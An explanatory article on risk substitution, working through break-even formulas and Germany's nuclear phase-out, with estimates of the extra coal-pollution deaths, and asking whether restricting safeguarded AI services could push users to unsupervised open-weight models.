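# When restricting a technology pushes people toward riskier substitutes, from nuclear power to AI

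## What does it mean for a restriction to push people toward a riskier substitute?

A restriction on a dangerous technology can increase some other danger, because the people who used the technology usually still want what it provided. In the standard example, a government closes a nuclear power station, and another plant has to supply the electricity that households and factories still use. If a coal-fired station supplies it, the risk of a reactor accident falls, but people breathe more soot and sulphur dioxide. Wind turbines would not add this pollution. The best-known case is Germany, which closed its last reactors in 2023. Some people now make a similar argument about artificial intelligence. They worry that limits on closely supervised AI services will send users to models that nobody supervises.

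A *restriction* is any ban, closure, access limit or costly requirement that a government, or the provider itself, places on a technology or service. An expensive safety rule counts because a high enough price drives people away much as a ban does. The *target risk* is the danger the restriction is meant to reduce, and a *countervailing risk* is a danger the restriction increases. A *substitute* is whatever people use instead of the restricted thing, whether it is safer, equally safe or riskier. In the power station example, the reactor accident is the target risk, coal is the substitute and air pollution is the countervailing risk.

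If a coal station would have run at full output anyway, its pollution is not part of the harm caused by closing a nuclear plant. Measuring the effect of a restriction therefore means estimating what would have happened without it (the *counterfactual*), which nobody can observe directly.

### Risk versus risk

The vocabulary comes mostly from John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a collection of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, but the complaint is older. In *Redistributing Risk* (1985), Whipple wrote that regulators ban things "only to see less desirable and, in many cases, more hazardous alternatives chosen". One of his examples was artificial sweeteners. Animal tests had made saccharin look more dangerous than cyclamate, so Canada banned saccharin and kept cyclamate. The United States did the reverse, perhaps because its regulators had looked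 at the two separately and several years apart. Whipple, who worked at the Electric Power Research Institute, also admitted that no one knew how common such cases were, and that many safety measures, if not most, work without conspicuously shifting risk.

Graham and Wiener turned the complaint into a method, which they called risk tradeoff analysis. The analyst lists the risks that a policy would raise or lower, then asks whether each countervailing risk is the same kind of harm as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. The answers give four types, shown here with examples from the literature.

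| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | *Risk offset*: consumers give up a sweetener that may cause cancer for another that may cause cancer | *Risk substitution*: a water utility cuts chlorine to lower cancer risk, and its customers catch more waterborne disease |
| **Different people** | *Risk transfer*: airbags save adults in crashes and kill some children | *Risk transformation*: the clean-up of a toxic site protects the neighbours from pollution and exposes workers to accidents |

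"Risk substitution" in this table means that one danger replaces another for the same people, whether or not anyone has changed products. A switch between products can belong in any of the four cells. The sweetener case, for example, is a switch that counts as an offset. Replacing nuclear power with coal is mostly a transformation, because the harm is heart and lung disease instead of radiation, and it falls on people downwind of the coal plants, who may live far from any reactor.

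In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, Rascoff and Revesz (2002) sorted the same material by cause, which suits the present question better. They define a substitution effect as a rule shifting people from one product or process to another that has risks of its own. In a direct tradeoff, by contrast, the safety measure itself does the damage. Their example is Tris, a flame retardant that protected children from burning pyjamas but raised their risk of some cancers. Toxicologists can study Tris in a laboratory, but a substitution effect also depends on how people react to a rule, so demonstrating one requires evidence that people moved to the substitute as well as laboratory evidence about its risks.

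Graham and Wiener asked who bears the new risk because regulators tend to overlook people outside their remit. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) reviewed the causes he and Graham had identified: agencies with a single mission and sometimes narrow legal powers, a fragmented government, mental shortcuts, the cost of making a broader decision, and the "omitted voices" of those whom the side effect would hurt. He also stressed that a full analysis counts side benefits along with side harms. Closing a coal mine, for instance, protects miners as well as the climate.

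Once the risks are identified, someone has to weigh them by probability, severity, the number and kind of people affected, timing and the quality of the evidence. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) presents the choice as a curve, with protection against the target risk on one axis and protection against the countervailing risk on the other. For example, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children by early 1997, according to the American road safety regulator. Weakening or disconnecting the airbags would save some children but lead to more adult deaths, which is a move along the curve. An airbag that adjusts to the person in the seat, or a rule that children ride in the back, can protect both groups, which shifts the curve outward. Graham and Wiener call this a "risk-superior move" and want regulators to look for one before accepting a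 trade-off.

A countervailing risk is not by itself a sufficient reason to drop a restriction. In the 1998 article, Wiener judged it "almost sure" that three decades of risk regulation had helped more than they had hurt, though he conceded that this is hard to test because it requires guessing what would have happened under different rules. He listed many examples to show how widespread the problem is, but he declined to vouch for each one and thought some were no doubt exaggerated. The added risk to the clean-up workers in the table, for example, is overstated unless the danger of the jobs they would otherwise have done is subtracted from the danger of the clean-up. *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification* (Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk, 2025) likewise argues that the new risk may be small compared with the reduction in the old one, and that where it is large, the answer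 may be a better-designed policy that still reduces the target risk.

### Sunstein on reactors and coal

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote the foreword to Graham and Wiener's book, discussed nuclear power a year later in *Health-Health Tradeoffs* (1996). He observed that regulation may make nuclear power safer but also makes it more expensive, and so ensures reliance on other sources such as coal-fired plants. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, had already discussed nuclear regulation and its side effects in a 1978 article that Sunstein cites.

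Sunstein asked why governments handle such trades badly and how much effort they should spend on them. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees reactors, while the Environmental Protection Agency oversees pollution from coal. An official who tightens reactor rules has no authority over the smoke that may follow, and would need a lot of unfamiliar information to predict it. Sunstein wanted agencies to aim for the lowest total risk, but he saw that they could spend all their time studying side effects and never regulate anything. He therefore proposed that an agency weigh the harm from delay and the cost of a study against the chance that the study would lead to a better decision. He acknowledged that this is circular, because an agency must already have some idea of a side effect's size to know whether it is worth investigating.

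He also wrote that Congress might reasonably tell the nuclear regulator to ignore coal if it thought reactor safety was an especially serious problem and the shift to coal was likely to be small. In the same essay, he stated confidently that costlier nuclear power means more coal, but the argument for ignoring coal could hold only if the increase were small. Both positions rest on assumptions about how much coal use would rise, and reasoning about incentives cannot settle which is right.

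Sunstein also questioned what counts as "riskier." An expert may rank dangers by expected deaths per year, but most people also care whether a risk is voluntary, whether it is fairly spread, whether it could produce a catastrophe and whether they particularly dread that kind of death. A count of deaths also ignores the ages of those who die, and Sunstein thought that a rule that saved thirteen children but endangered fifteen elderly people might well be worth having. Nuclear power and coal differ on nearly all these points, since a reactor accident is rare, sudden and frightening, while coal smoke shortens lives year after year without any single memorable event. Two people who agree on all the figures could therefore still disagree about which is riskier.

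The title of Sunstein's essay, "Health-Health Tradeoffs," can mislead because he also used the term for a second idea, that costly regulation makes people poorer and poorer people die younger. Wiener argued for keeping the two ideas separate. A rule's cost does not determine whether people switch to a dangerous substitute, since they could switch even if the rule cost nothing.

### What substitution is not

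One rule can cause several reactions at once. Esty (1996), in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of Graham and Wiener's book, summarised Graham's chapter on American fuel-economy standards. Efficient cars are cheaper to run, so people drive more. The standards raise the price of new cars, so some owners keep their old, inefficient ones for longer. Manufacturers also make cars smaller, which makes crashes more dangerous for the people inside. Keeping an old car and buying a smaller one are both substitution, but driving extra miles in the same car is not, although it also reduces the benefit of the rule.

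People may also take less care because they feel protected, which economists and psychologists call risk compensation. The economist Kip Viscusi found that accidental poisonings rose along with the use of child-resistant caps on medicine bottles, and suggested that the caps had made parents careless about where they kept the pills. The finding, as Whipple reports it, is a correlation. Even if Viscusi's explanation is right, the parents kept using the same medicine, so this is not substitution, which would show up in the products people choose rather than in how they handle them.

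*Circumvention* differs from substitution because people keep using the restricted thing despite the restriction. If a government blocks a social network, a user can install a virtual private network, software that makes the connection appear to come from another country, and carry on with the same account. The restriction has failed to reduce the target risk for that user, but it has not moved them to anything else. A researcher who sees local traffic to the network fall may wrongly count this person as having left. Smuggled and home-made goods are harder to classify. A smuggled bottle of a factory-made spirit is circumvention, but moonshine that contains methanol is in practice a riskier substitute for the legal drink, even if the buyer thinks of it as the same thing.

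Restrictions can also change what competitors do. Suppose a government orders its own AI developers to pause for six months, and developers abroad see a chance to catch up, so they hire more engineers and buy more chips. No user has switched products, so this is acceleration rather than substitution. Any countervailing risk comes from faster and perhaps more careless development elsewhere, and evidence for it would appear in budgets, hiring and release dates. A restriction can also cause *leakage*, in which the restricted activity itself moves to a place, company or group that the rule does not cover, as when a laboratory relocates. Critics of a restriction may cite substitution, acceleration and leakage together, but each can occur without the others.

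### The AI version of the question

For AI, the counterpart of the reactor is a *safeguarded model*, which people use through a service such as ChatGPT or Claude. The provider trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors use and can withdraw access. On the pessimistic view, the counterpart of coal is an *open-weight model*. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model without the developer's supervision. Many open-weight models also refuse harmful requests, but a person who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Suppose a government bans a safeguarded service, costly rules raise its price, or the provider cuts off a group of customers. Those customers still have code to write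 and questions to ask, so some may download an open-weight model, and a few of them may want help with something dangerous that the old service would have refused or noticed. Others may move to a rival service with similar safeguards, find a way back to the old one, or do without. The fear is that enough customers will switch to sufficiently dangerous open-weight models that the restriction does more harm than good.

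## When does switching cancel the benefit of a restriction?

The amount of switching needed to cancel a restriction's benefit depends on how much more dangerous the substitute is. If the substitute is twice as dangerous as the restricted technology, the restriction increases total harm once more than half of the lost use moves to it. If the substitute is a hundred times as dangerous, the threshold falls to one per cent.

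### The break-even point

Suppose a restriction removes Q units of use, each of which caused harm h on average, so that it avoids a harm of Q × h. Part of the lost use then moves to substitutes. The share that moves to a given substitute is its *diversion ratio*, written d. A first substitute with harm h₁ per unit adds Q × d₁ × h₁, a second adds Q × d₂ × h₂, and so on, which gives

**change in harm = Q × (d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + … − h)**

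If the result is positive, the restriction has done more harm than good. The diversion ratios can add up to less than one, because some people do without. Circumvention reduces Q, which makes the restriction's effect smaller, whether good or bad.

With a single substitute, the added harm equals the avoided harm when d₁h₁ = h, or d₁ = h/h₁. This value of d₁ is the *break-even diversion*. It doesn't depend on Q, so it is the same whether a ban affects ten users or ten million, provided the harm per unit of use stays the same.

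Suppose an online service leads to 10 injuries per million uses, and a substitute leads to 30. A ban that ends a million uses of the service prevents 10 injuries. If a fifth of those uses move to the substitute, they cause 6 injuries, so the ban still prevents 4 overall. If half move, they cause 15, so the ban results in 5 more injuries than it prevents. The benefit is exactly cancelled when one third (10/30) of the uses move.

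Substitutes that are only as risky as the original also reduce a ban's benefit. Suppose half of the lost uses go to a rival service with the same injury rate as the old one. Those uses still cause 5 injuries, so the ban can prevent at most 5, and the break-even share for the dangerous substitute falls from a third to a sixth. If every lost use moves to a substitute, harm rises whenever the average risk of the substitutes, weighted by the share of lost use each one takes, is higher than the risk of the original.

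### Nuclear power and what replaces it

Published estimates of h and h₁ exist for electricity. The research website Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* lists deaths from air pollution and accidents per terawatt-hour, about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Its figure for nuclear power is 0.03. The table compares that with the figures for four replacements, and the last column is for the hypothetical closure of a plant that generates 10 terawatt-hours a year, roughly the output of one large reactor.

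| Replacement | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Break-even diversion | Change in deaths per year if it replaces all 10 terawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.62 | 0.12% | +246 |
| Gas | 2.82 | 1.1% | +28 |
| Wind | 0.04 | 75% | +0.1 |
| Solar | 0.02 | none | −0.1 |

On these figures, closing the reactor causes more deaths than it prevents if coal supplies more than about one unit in 820 of the lost electricity, or if gas supplies more than about one unit in 95. Our World in Data warns that the uncertainties around the three lowest rates, those for nuclear, wind and solar, probably overlap. For practical purposes, then, replacing nuclear power with wind or solar leaves the number of deaths unchanged.

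A mix of sources usually replaces a closed reactor. Suppose coal supplies 20 per cent of the lost electricity, gas 30 per cent and wind 40 per cent, while lower demand covers the remaining 10 per cent. The closure then leads to about 58 extra deaths a year. Coal causes about 85 per cent of the deaths from the replacement power, although it replaces only a fifth of the reactor's output. The estimated effect of a real closure, such as Germany's, therefore depends mainly on how much coal was in the mix.

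These death rates are approximate. The nuclear rate is the 433 deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident plus the 2,314 from the 2011 Fukushima accident, divided by all the nuclear electricity generated worldwide from 1965 to 2021. It averages old and new designs, so a particular reactor may be safer or more dangerous. The coal and gas rates come from a 2007 study of European power stations, which have better pollution controls than most. Hannah Ritchie, who wrote the article, thinks these rates are too low for the world as a whole. More recent research on air pollution implies a global rate for coal of 93 to 224 deaths per terawatt-hour, which would lower the break-even to between 0.01 and 0.03 per cent. But a modern coal plant far from any city probably kills fewer people than the average one.

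These corrections can greatly change the estimated number of deaths, but they don't justify replacing nuclear power with coal. Even if nuclear power were ten times as deadly as estimated, the break-even for coal would be only 1.2 per cent. The rates also leave out climate change, and coal emits more than a hundred times as much greenhouse gas per unit of electricity as nuclear power.

### What the formula leaves out

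The formula leaves out what users lose when a technology is restricted. Those who give it up lose all of its value to them, while those who switch lose the difference in value between it and the substitute. In the online service example, suppose a regulator judges these losses to be as bad as 4 injuries per million uses. Before counting the harm from switching, the ban's net benefit is then only 6 injuries per million uses, and the break-even falls from a third to 6/30, or 20 per cent.

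This loss tends to be larger when the diversion ratio is low. In *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, Conlon and Mortimer (2021) show that in a standard economic model of consumer choice, the products that add the most value are those without close substitutes, whose buyers would otherwise often buy nothing. Banning such a product causes little switching, so the ban is unlikely to backfire as Whipple feared, but the product's users lose more.

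A restriction's side benefits raise the break-even. Closing a reactor, for example, also ends its production of radioactive waste and removes a possible target for an attack. If such benefits are worth s per unit of use, the break-even becomes (h + s)/h₁. For nuclear power and coal, raising it to 10 per cent would take side benefits worth about 2.4 deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly eighty times the harm already counted in nuclear power's death rate. Someone who accepts the published rates and still favours closure must believe the side benefits are that large, or expect coal to replace almost none of the lost power.

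The net effect of a restriction can change over time, because a restriction can change what people build. Suppose that coal supplies a fifth of the closed reactor's electricity for two years and wind supplies the rest, after which wind supplies everything. The closure causes about 99 deaths in those two years. Switching fully to wind does not offset those deaths, since wind is no safer than the reactor was. But suppose the closure also prompts investors to build wind farms they would not otherwise have built, and these generate an extra terawatt-hour a year that displaces coal. That saves about 25 lives a year, which offsets the earlier deaths in four years.

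Investment can also increase the harm from switching. A utility may replace the reactor with a new coal station and run it for decades. In a consumer market, the makers of a riskier product may use the income from their new customers to improve it, and so attract people who never used the restricted product. Even a perfect estimate of d would not include these people, because they are not part of the lost use.

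The formula also uses averages, although users differ. Suppose that one per cent of the uses of the invented service cause all 10 of its injuries, and that the substitute makes each of those uses three times as harmful. After the ban, only a tenth of total use moves to the substitute, well below the break-even of a third. But if the people behind the harmful uses are determined and 90 per cent of their use moves, injuries rise from 10 to 27. If none of it moves, injuries fall to zero, however many harmless users switch. The relevant diversion ratio is therefore the one for the harmful uses, which can differ greatly from the ratio for all uses. For a technology that most people use harmlessly and a few might use to do great damage, data on total use could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a restriction reduces harm.

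### Routine harm and rare catastrophe

An average harm rate is least reliable when most of the harm comes from a few disasters. Hydropower has killed 1.3 people per terawatt-hour since 1965, according to Our World in Data. Nearly all of them died when the Banqiao dam in China failed in 1975, killing about 171,000 people. Without that failure the rate is 0.04, the same as for wind. The break-even for replacing nuclear power with hydropower is 2.3 per cent if the analyst includes Banqiao and 75 per cent if not. Leaving it out ignores a real disaster, but including it assumes that today's dams are as likely to fail as those of the 1970s.

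The same doubt applies to nuclear power, whose record might be good because the world has been lucky. If a reactor accident between 1965 and 2021 had killed as many people as Banqiao, the nuclear death rate would be about 1.8 per terawatt-hour instead of 0.03. The break-even would rise to 7 per cent for coal and 64 per cent for gas. Nuclear power would still be safer than either, but a closure that led to a little coal or a moderate amount of gas could then save lives on balance. To match coal's death rate, nuclear accidents would have had to kill about 2.4 million people over that period. Nuclear power's advantage over coal is therefore very hard to overturn, but its advantage over gas depends more on beliefs about accidents that have not happened.

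In other cases, counting rare accidents can reverse the conclusion about whether a restriction saves lives. Suppose a technology kills 10 people in an ordinary year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000. The accident risk adds 100 expected deaths a year, for a total of 110. If a ban moves everyone to a substitute that kills 60 people every year and cannot cause a catastrophe, routine deaths rise by 50 a year, but total expected deaths fall by 50.

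The ban would almost always look like a mistake, because there is about a 97 per cent chance that the old technology would have gone thirty years without the accident. In that case, the ban leads to 1,500 deaths and prevents no accident. Whether it was wise depends on the yearly chance of the accident, which is hard to estimate from thirty years of data. The ban lowers expected deaths if that chance is above 1 in 2,000 and raises them if it is below.

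A restriction can also reduce visible harm while increasing expected harm. Suppose the restricted technology kills 50 people a year and cannot cause a catastrophe, while the substitute kills 10 in an ordinary year but carries the same 1 in 1,000 annual chance of killing 100,000. Switching to the substitute reduces routine deaths by 40 a year but raises total expected deaths by 60 a year. Officials who tracked only the yearly death counts would think the restriction had worked until an accident happened.

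These sums treat one accident that kills 100,000 people as exactly as bad as 100,000 separate deaths. Sunstein pointed out that many people consider the single accident worse, and giving extra weight to catastrophes makes it easier to justify restricting whatever might cause one. Nobody has a long enough record of AI models to estimate how likely they are to cause a catastrophe, so a dispute about restricting a supervised service may depend mainly on whether a catastrophe is more likely to come from that service or from an open-weight model.

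### How economists estimate diversion

Competition authorities need diversion ratios to judge mergers, because two firms whose customers often switch between them can raise prices more easily once they combine. Conlon and Mortimer define the ratio as the fraction of people leaving a product who switch to a given substitute. When a product disappears, all of its buyers leave, so if nothing else changes, the ratio is the substitute's gain in sales divided by the missing product's former sales.

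Researchers can use surveys to ask people what they would switch to before an option is removed. The British competition authority asks shoppers where they would go if their store closed. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose a book and then made a second choice, which let the researchers count how many people switched from each title to each of the others. *Merger Analysis with Unobserved Prices* (2024) adds that companies' internal documents often include studies of where lost spending goes.

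Whether switching cancels the benefit can depend on whether a restriction raises the product's price or removes it from sale. A price rise drives away the customers who care most about price, whereas a removal affects everyone. Using a model of the American car market, Conlon and Mortimer estimated that after a small price rise, around 20 per cent of the people who abandon a typical car would buy no new car. If the car were removed from the market, around 15 per cent would buy none. The gap arises because low-income buyers react most to the price and are also the most likely to go without. A costly safety rule and a ban on the same product can therefore have different diversion ratios, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

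Conlon and Mortimer also carried out a real removal, described in a 2019 version of *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, with a company that ran snack machines in office buildings around Chicago. The company's drivers removed one popular product at a time from 66 machines, for two and a half to three weeks at each site, and put up a card apologising for the temporary shortage. While Snickers bars were missing, weekly sales of Peanut M&Ms rose from about 310 to 473. The machines normally sold about 300 Snickers a week, so simply comparing ordinary weeks with removal weeks would give a diversion ratio of 54 per cent.

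That figure is much too high. Total snack sales also rose, from 4,892 to 5,358 a week, and removing a chocolate bar is very unlikely to have caused that. Many of the removals were in the summer of 2007, when demand was strong, so some of the extra M&Ms went to people who had never wanted a Snickers. Conlon and Mortimer therefore compared each removal week with other weeks at the same machine when total sales were equal to that week's or higher by no more than usual Snickers sales. This lowered the estimate to 39 per cent.

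Even then, the estimates for the products that gained added up to about 300 per cent, while other products appeared to have negative diversion. Each lost sale of a Snickers can lead to at most one sale of something else, so the researchers required every share to be at least zero and all of them, including the share for buying nothing, to add up to 100 per cent. This brought the diversion ratio for Peanut M&Ms down to 18 per cent. If the M&Ms had been the dangerous substitute in the invented example, where the break-even was one third, the first two estimates would have counted against the ban and the last in its favour.

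The last estimate is the most credible of the three, but it depends heavily on the adding-up rule, which Conlon and Mortimer advise treating with caution. The rule requires a complete list of the alternatives. The estimate also puts 23 per cent of the lost sales under "buying nothing", which only means buying nothing from the machine. Some people may have gone without a snack, while others may have bought a Snickers in a shop across the street, and the machines' sales records don't show which.

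AI services make before-and-after comparisons even harder because the market changes quickly. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied how use shifted when new models appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of AI models. Such a study, he writes, must assume that nothing else of similar importance happens at the same time and that the event does not draw people to the platform or drive them away. Total use of OpenRouter grew about fivefold between January and April 2025, so most substitutes for a model withdrawn in that period would have gained users anyway.

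Comparing market shares instead of totals removes the effect of overall growth, but shares have trends of their own. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that, on the same platform, an established model loses about a fifth of its revenue share in four weeks even when no comparable rival has just come out. It also found that developers take about five and a half weeks to make half of their adjustment to a change in the available models. In a comparison over two or three weeks, an existing trend can therefore look like switching, while much of the actual switching can come too late to be counted.

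## What replaced Germany's nuclear power, and how many deaths followed?

Coal stations replaced most of the nuclear electricity that Germany lost between 2011 and 2017, and the extra air pollution probably killed between 500 and 1,100 people a year. Published estimates of the deaths from the whole phase-out range from 5,800 to more than 24,000. The estimates differ mainly because of different assumptions about how German power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open.

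### From Fukushima to the last closure

In 2010 Germany had 17 reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had decided a decade earlier to close them all by about 2022. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' operating lives, allowing the newest to run into the 2030s. The Fukushima accident began in Japan on 11 March 2011. About 250,000 people protested across Germany over the following weeks, and the government suspended the extension and took eight older reactors offline. By May it had decided to close those eight permanently and the other nine by 2022.

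The eight reactors had a capacity of 8.4 gigawatts (GW), close to 5 per cent of the country's generating capacity. Two of them were already idle, Krümmel since 2009 and Brunsbüttel since 2007, according to *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report by Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues (2026) for the campaign group WePlanet. One more reactor closed in 2015, one at the end of 2017, one at the end of 2019 and three at the end of 2021. The last three were due to close at the end of 2022, but the government kept them running until 15 April 2023 because of the energy crisis caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

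The government made no cost-benefit assessment to support the 2011 decision, according to *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, from the Toulouse School of Economics. Public debate was mostly about electricity prices and carbon emissions. Air pollution was "a second order consideration at best", the economist Stephen Jarvis told Grist, an environmental magazine.

### How Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated what filled the gap

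*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019), a working paper covering 2010 to 2017, is the most detailed study of the closures. Simply comparing the start and end of that period would show little about the effect of the closures, because other things changed too. Coal output stayed roughly constant, but renewable capacity more than doubled, coal became cheaper, and companies closed some fossil-fuel plants and opened others.

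The first comparison covers only the twelve months before and the twelve months after the reactors stopped on 15 March 2011. At the same level of demand (after subtracting wind and solar output), nuclear stations produced about 5 GW less than before. Hard coal stations produced 2 to 3 GW more and gas stations about 2 GW more. Stations burning lignite, a soft brown coal, added about 1 GW when demand was low. Nobody can plan and build a power station in a year, so companies could respond only by running existing plants harder. This is good evidence that fossil fuels filled the gap at first. It doesn't show which plants ran harder, which matters because smoke near a city harms more people than smoke in the countryside.

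For the longer period, Jarvis and colleagues used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017. Hourly data for individual plants don't go back further than 2015. The model predicts how hard each plant runs from electricity demand, the weather, the plant's fuel costs and design, and the availability of other plants. It treats each cross-border power link as another plant, with negative output when Germany exports.

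They then ran the model twice for every hour from 2010 to 2017, first with the conditions that actually occurred and then as if the closed reactors had kept running at 80 per cent of capacity on average. In the second run the reactors' output comes off the demand that other plants must meet, so those plants produce less. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the closures. Nuclear output was 53.2 terawatt-hours a year lower, and the replacement came from these sources:

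| Source | Extra supply per year (terawatt-hours) | Share of the lost nuclear output |
|---|---|---|
| Hard coal | 28.5 | 54% |
| Net imports | 10.2 | 19% |
| Gas | 8.3 | 16% |
| Other fossil fuels, mainly lignite | about 6 | 12% |

The two kinds of coal together replaced about 65 per cent of the lost nuclear power, more than five hundred times coal's break-even diversion of 0.12 per cent. No plausible error in the model could bring the share down to that level. Errors from three possible sources could still change the estimated number of deaths a good deal.

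To test the model's accuracy, Jarvis and colleagues hid a random fifth of the data at a time and had the model predict it. The model explained 61 per cent of the variation in hourly output and 93 per cent of the variation in annual output, compared with 37 and 63 per cent for an ordinary regression. But a plant's output at two o'clock is usually close to its output at three, and a random split can put one hour in the training data and the other in the test. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (Cerqua, Letta and Pinto, 2024) shows that ignoring this kind of structure makes a model look more accurate than it is. Hiding whole plants or whole years would have been a harder test. As a separate check, the working paper compares the model's predictions with readings from nearby pollution monitors, and the match is about as good for 2010–2017 as for the three years with plant data.

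The assumed nuclear output may also be too high. Eighty per cent of 8.4 GW is 6.7 GW, but actual output fell by only about 5 GW when the eight reactors stopped. Two of the eight were already idle, which would explain the difference, since 80 per cent of their capacity is 1.7 GW. If the model counts them like the other six, as the paper's description suggests, it assumes that their owners would have restarted them. If they would have stayed idle, the estimated loss of output for the first years is about a third too large.

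Finally, the main version of the model holds wind and solar output at its actual level in both runs, so renewables replace none of the lost nuclear power by assumption. This is the part of the study most open to criticism, and Jarvis and colleagues tested it separately.

### From extra coal to deaths

To estimate deaths, the working paper first converts each plant's extra output into extra fuel, and the fuel into sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot, using the emission rates that the plant's owner reported to the European Union. By this calculation, the closures raised German power stations' emissions of each pollutant by about 12 per cent. The paper then applies published estimates of the health damage from pollution at particular places. Some come from a 2018 report by Europe Beyond Coal, a campaign against coal power, but that report covered only about a tenth of the plants in the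 study. The paper gives each remaining plant the damage rate of the nearest place with an estimate, on average 29 kilometres away.

Jarvis and colleagues put the cost of the resulting deaths at 8.7 billion dollars a year. That is about 1,100 deaths a year at the 7.9 million dollars they assigned to each, a value based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to their lives. Hard coal accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the deaths.

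Jarvis and colleagues also made an estimate using air pollution monitors instead of reported emissions. They measured how much pollution near a plant rises on days when it runs harder, multiplied that by the extra output due to the closures, and applied a European study of pollution and death rates. This gave 4.3 billion dollars a year, or about 540 deaths. The working paper calls the two results "remarkably consistent", although the estimate from reported emissions is twice as high. They prefer the higher number because it covers more pollutants and follows them further from the plant. That seems reasonable, since the monitor method counts only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, about 7.5 per cent of the population, and fine particles travel much further. Even so, the gap is large for two methods that rely on the same model of how the plants would have run.

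According to the working paper, the phase-out cost a total of 12.2 billion dollars a year. Deaths account for over 70 per cent of that. The rest is 1.8 billion for 36.3 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide, 1.6 billion for fuel and other running costs, and 0.2 billion for illness, less 0.2 billion for the accident risk and waste costs avoided.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha published a revised version in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2022, with an estimated cost of 3 to 8 billion euros a year. The working paper's estimate of 12.2 billion dollars was about 10.4 billion euros at the exchange rate it uses elsewhere, so the new estimate is about a quarter lower at the top of its range and about 70 per cent lower at the bottom. Coal and imports are still the main replacements, and deaths still account for most of the cost. The data also seem to have changed, since *Out of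 phase*, a project summary from emLab at the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes records that run to 2019.

The figure of 1,100 deaths should be credited to the working paper, because the abstract of the 2022 article gives no number of deaths. The lower cost can't be used to calculate a new death count, because it also depends on the dollar value assigned to each death. In the working paper, valuing each death at 3 million dollars reduces the cost of air pollution from 8.7 billion to 3.3 billion dollars without changing the number of deaths.

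### Whether accident risk could justify the closures

Earlier researchers estimated the cost of nuclear accidents and waste at 1 to 4 euros per megawatt-hour. Jarvis and colleagues used 3 dollars, which means the closures avoid 0.2 billion dollars a year in accident and waste costs. Even at ten times that rate, the savings would be about 2 billion dollars a year, well below the cost of the pollution.

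Since these figures depend on a guess about how likely an accident is, the working paper also calculates how likely one would have to be for the closures to be worth their cost. If the closures cost $12 billion a year for 21 years, until the early 2030s, when the reactors would have closed anyway, the total is about $250 billion. The highest estimate of the cost of Fukushima is about $750 billion, so the closures break even if they prevented a one-in-three chance of an equally costly accident in Germany.

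The actual chance was probably much smaller. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), which Jarvis and colleagues cite, estimates a 50 per cent chance of another accident at least as bad as Fukushima, anywhere in the world, over 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors. If its reactors were as dangerous as the average, the chance of such an accident there over 21 years was between 0.4 and 1 per cent.

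The 2022 article's lower cost, 3 billion euros a year, narrows the gap but doesn't close it. To justify that cost, the closures would have to prevent a one-in-ten chance of an accident like Fukushima, or a 1 per cent chance of one costing about 7 trillion dollars, roughly ten times the highest estimate for Fukushima. Someone could believe that an accident upwind of a large city would cost that much, or could consider a catastrophe worse than the same harm spread over many years. The accident record is also short, and Wheatley and colleagues point out that their results describe a world fleet of mostly older designs. Accident risk is uncertain enough to make disliking nuclear power reasonable, but justifying these closures requires an estimate far outside the published range.

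### Why one total is four times another

Núñez-Mujica and colleagues estimate that the phase-out had caused more than 24,000 deaths by March 2026. WePlanet, which published their report with the Anthropocene Institute, campaigns for nuclear power, and the researchers end the report by urging other countries to preserve and expand nuclear power. This advocacy is a reason to check the calculation, which is simple enough for anyone to redo.

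WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* subtracts Germany's actual nuclear output in each later year from its 2010 output of 133 terawatt-hours. The differences add up to about 800 terawatt-hours by the end of 2023 and 1,086 by March 2026. The report assumes that coal replaced 98 per cent of this lost output and gas 2 per cent until 2023, with more gas after that. It then multiplies the coal output by 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour and the gas output by 2.8, rates that come from the same 2007 study as Our World in Data's. An earlier edition, which stopped at 2023, estimated 19,200 deaths.

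The total is almost proportional to the share that coal is supposed to have replaced. Here is the same sum for the 800 terawatt-hours lost by 2023, with the same death rates and other mixes:

| What replaced the lost 800 terawatt-hours | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 98% coal, 2% gas (the WePlanet assumption) | 19,200 |
| 65% coal, 16% gas, 19% imports (the mix in the 2019 working paper) | 13,100, plus any abroad |
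| 50% coal, 50% wind | 9,800 |
| 25% coal, 75% wind | 4,900 |

The death rate for coal, 24.5 per terawatt-hour, is less of a problem. It lies between the two rates that the working paper's results imply for hard coal, about 31 using reported emissions and about 13 using monitor readings.

A coal share of 98 per cent is hard to believe because Germany trades electricity with its neighbours all day. With more nuclear power, it would have burned less coal, but it would also have burned less gas and exported more electricity. The report's emissions figures imply that coal's share fell to about 58 per cent in 2024 and 52 per cent in 2025. The drop from 98 to 58 per cent in one year looks more like the result of a new method than a change in how the grid worked.

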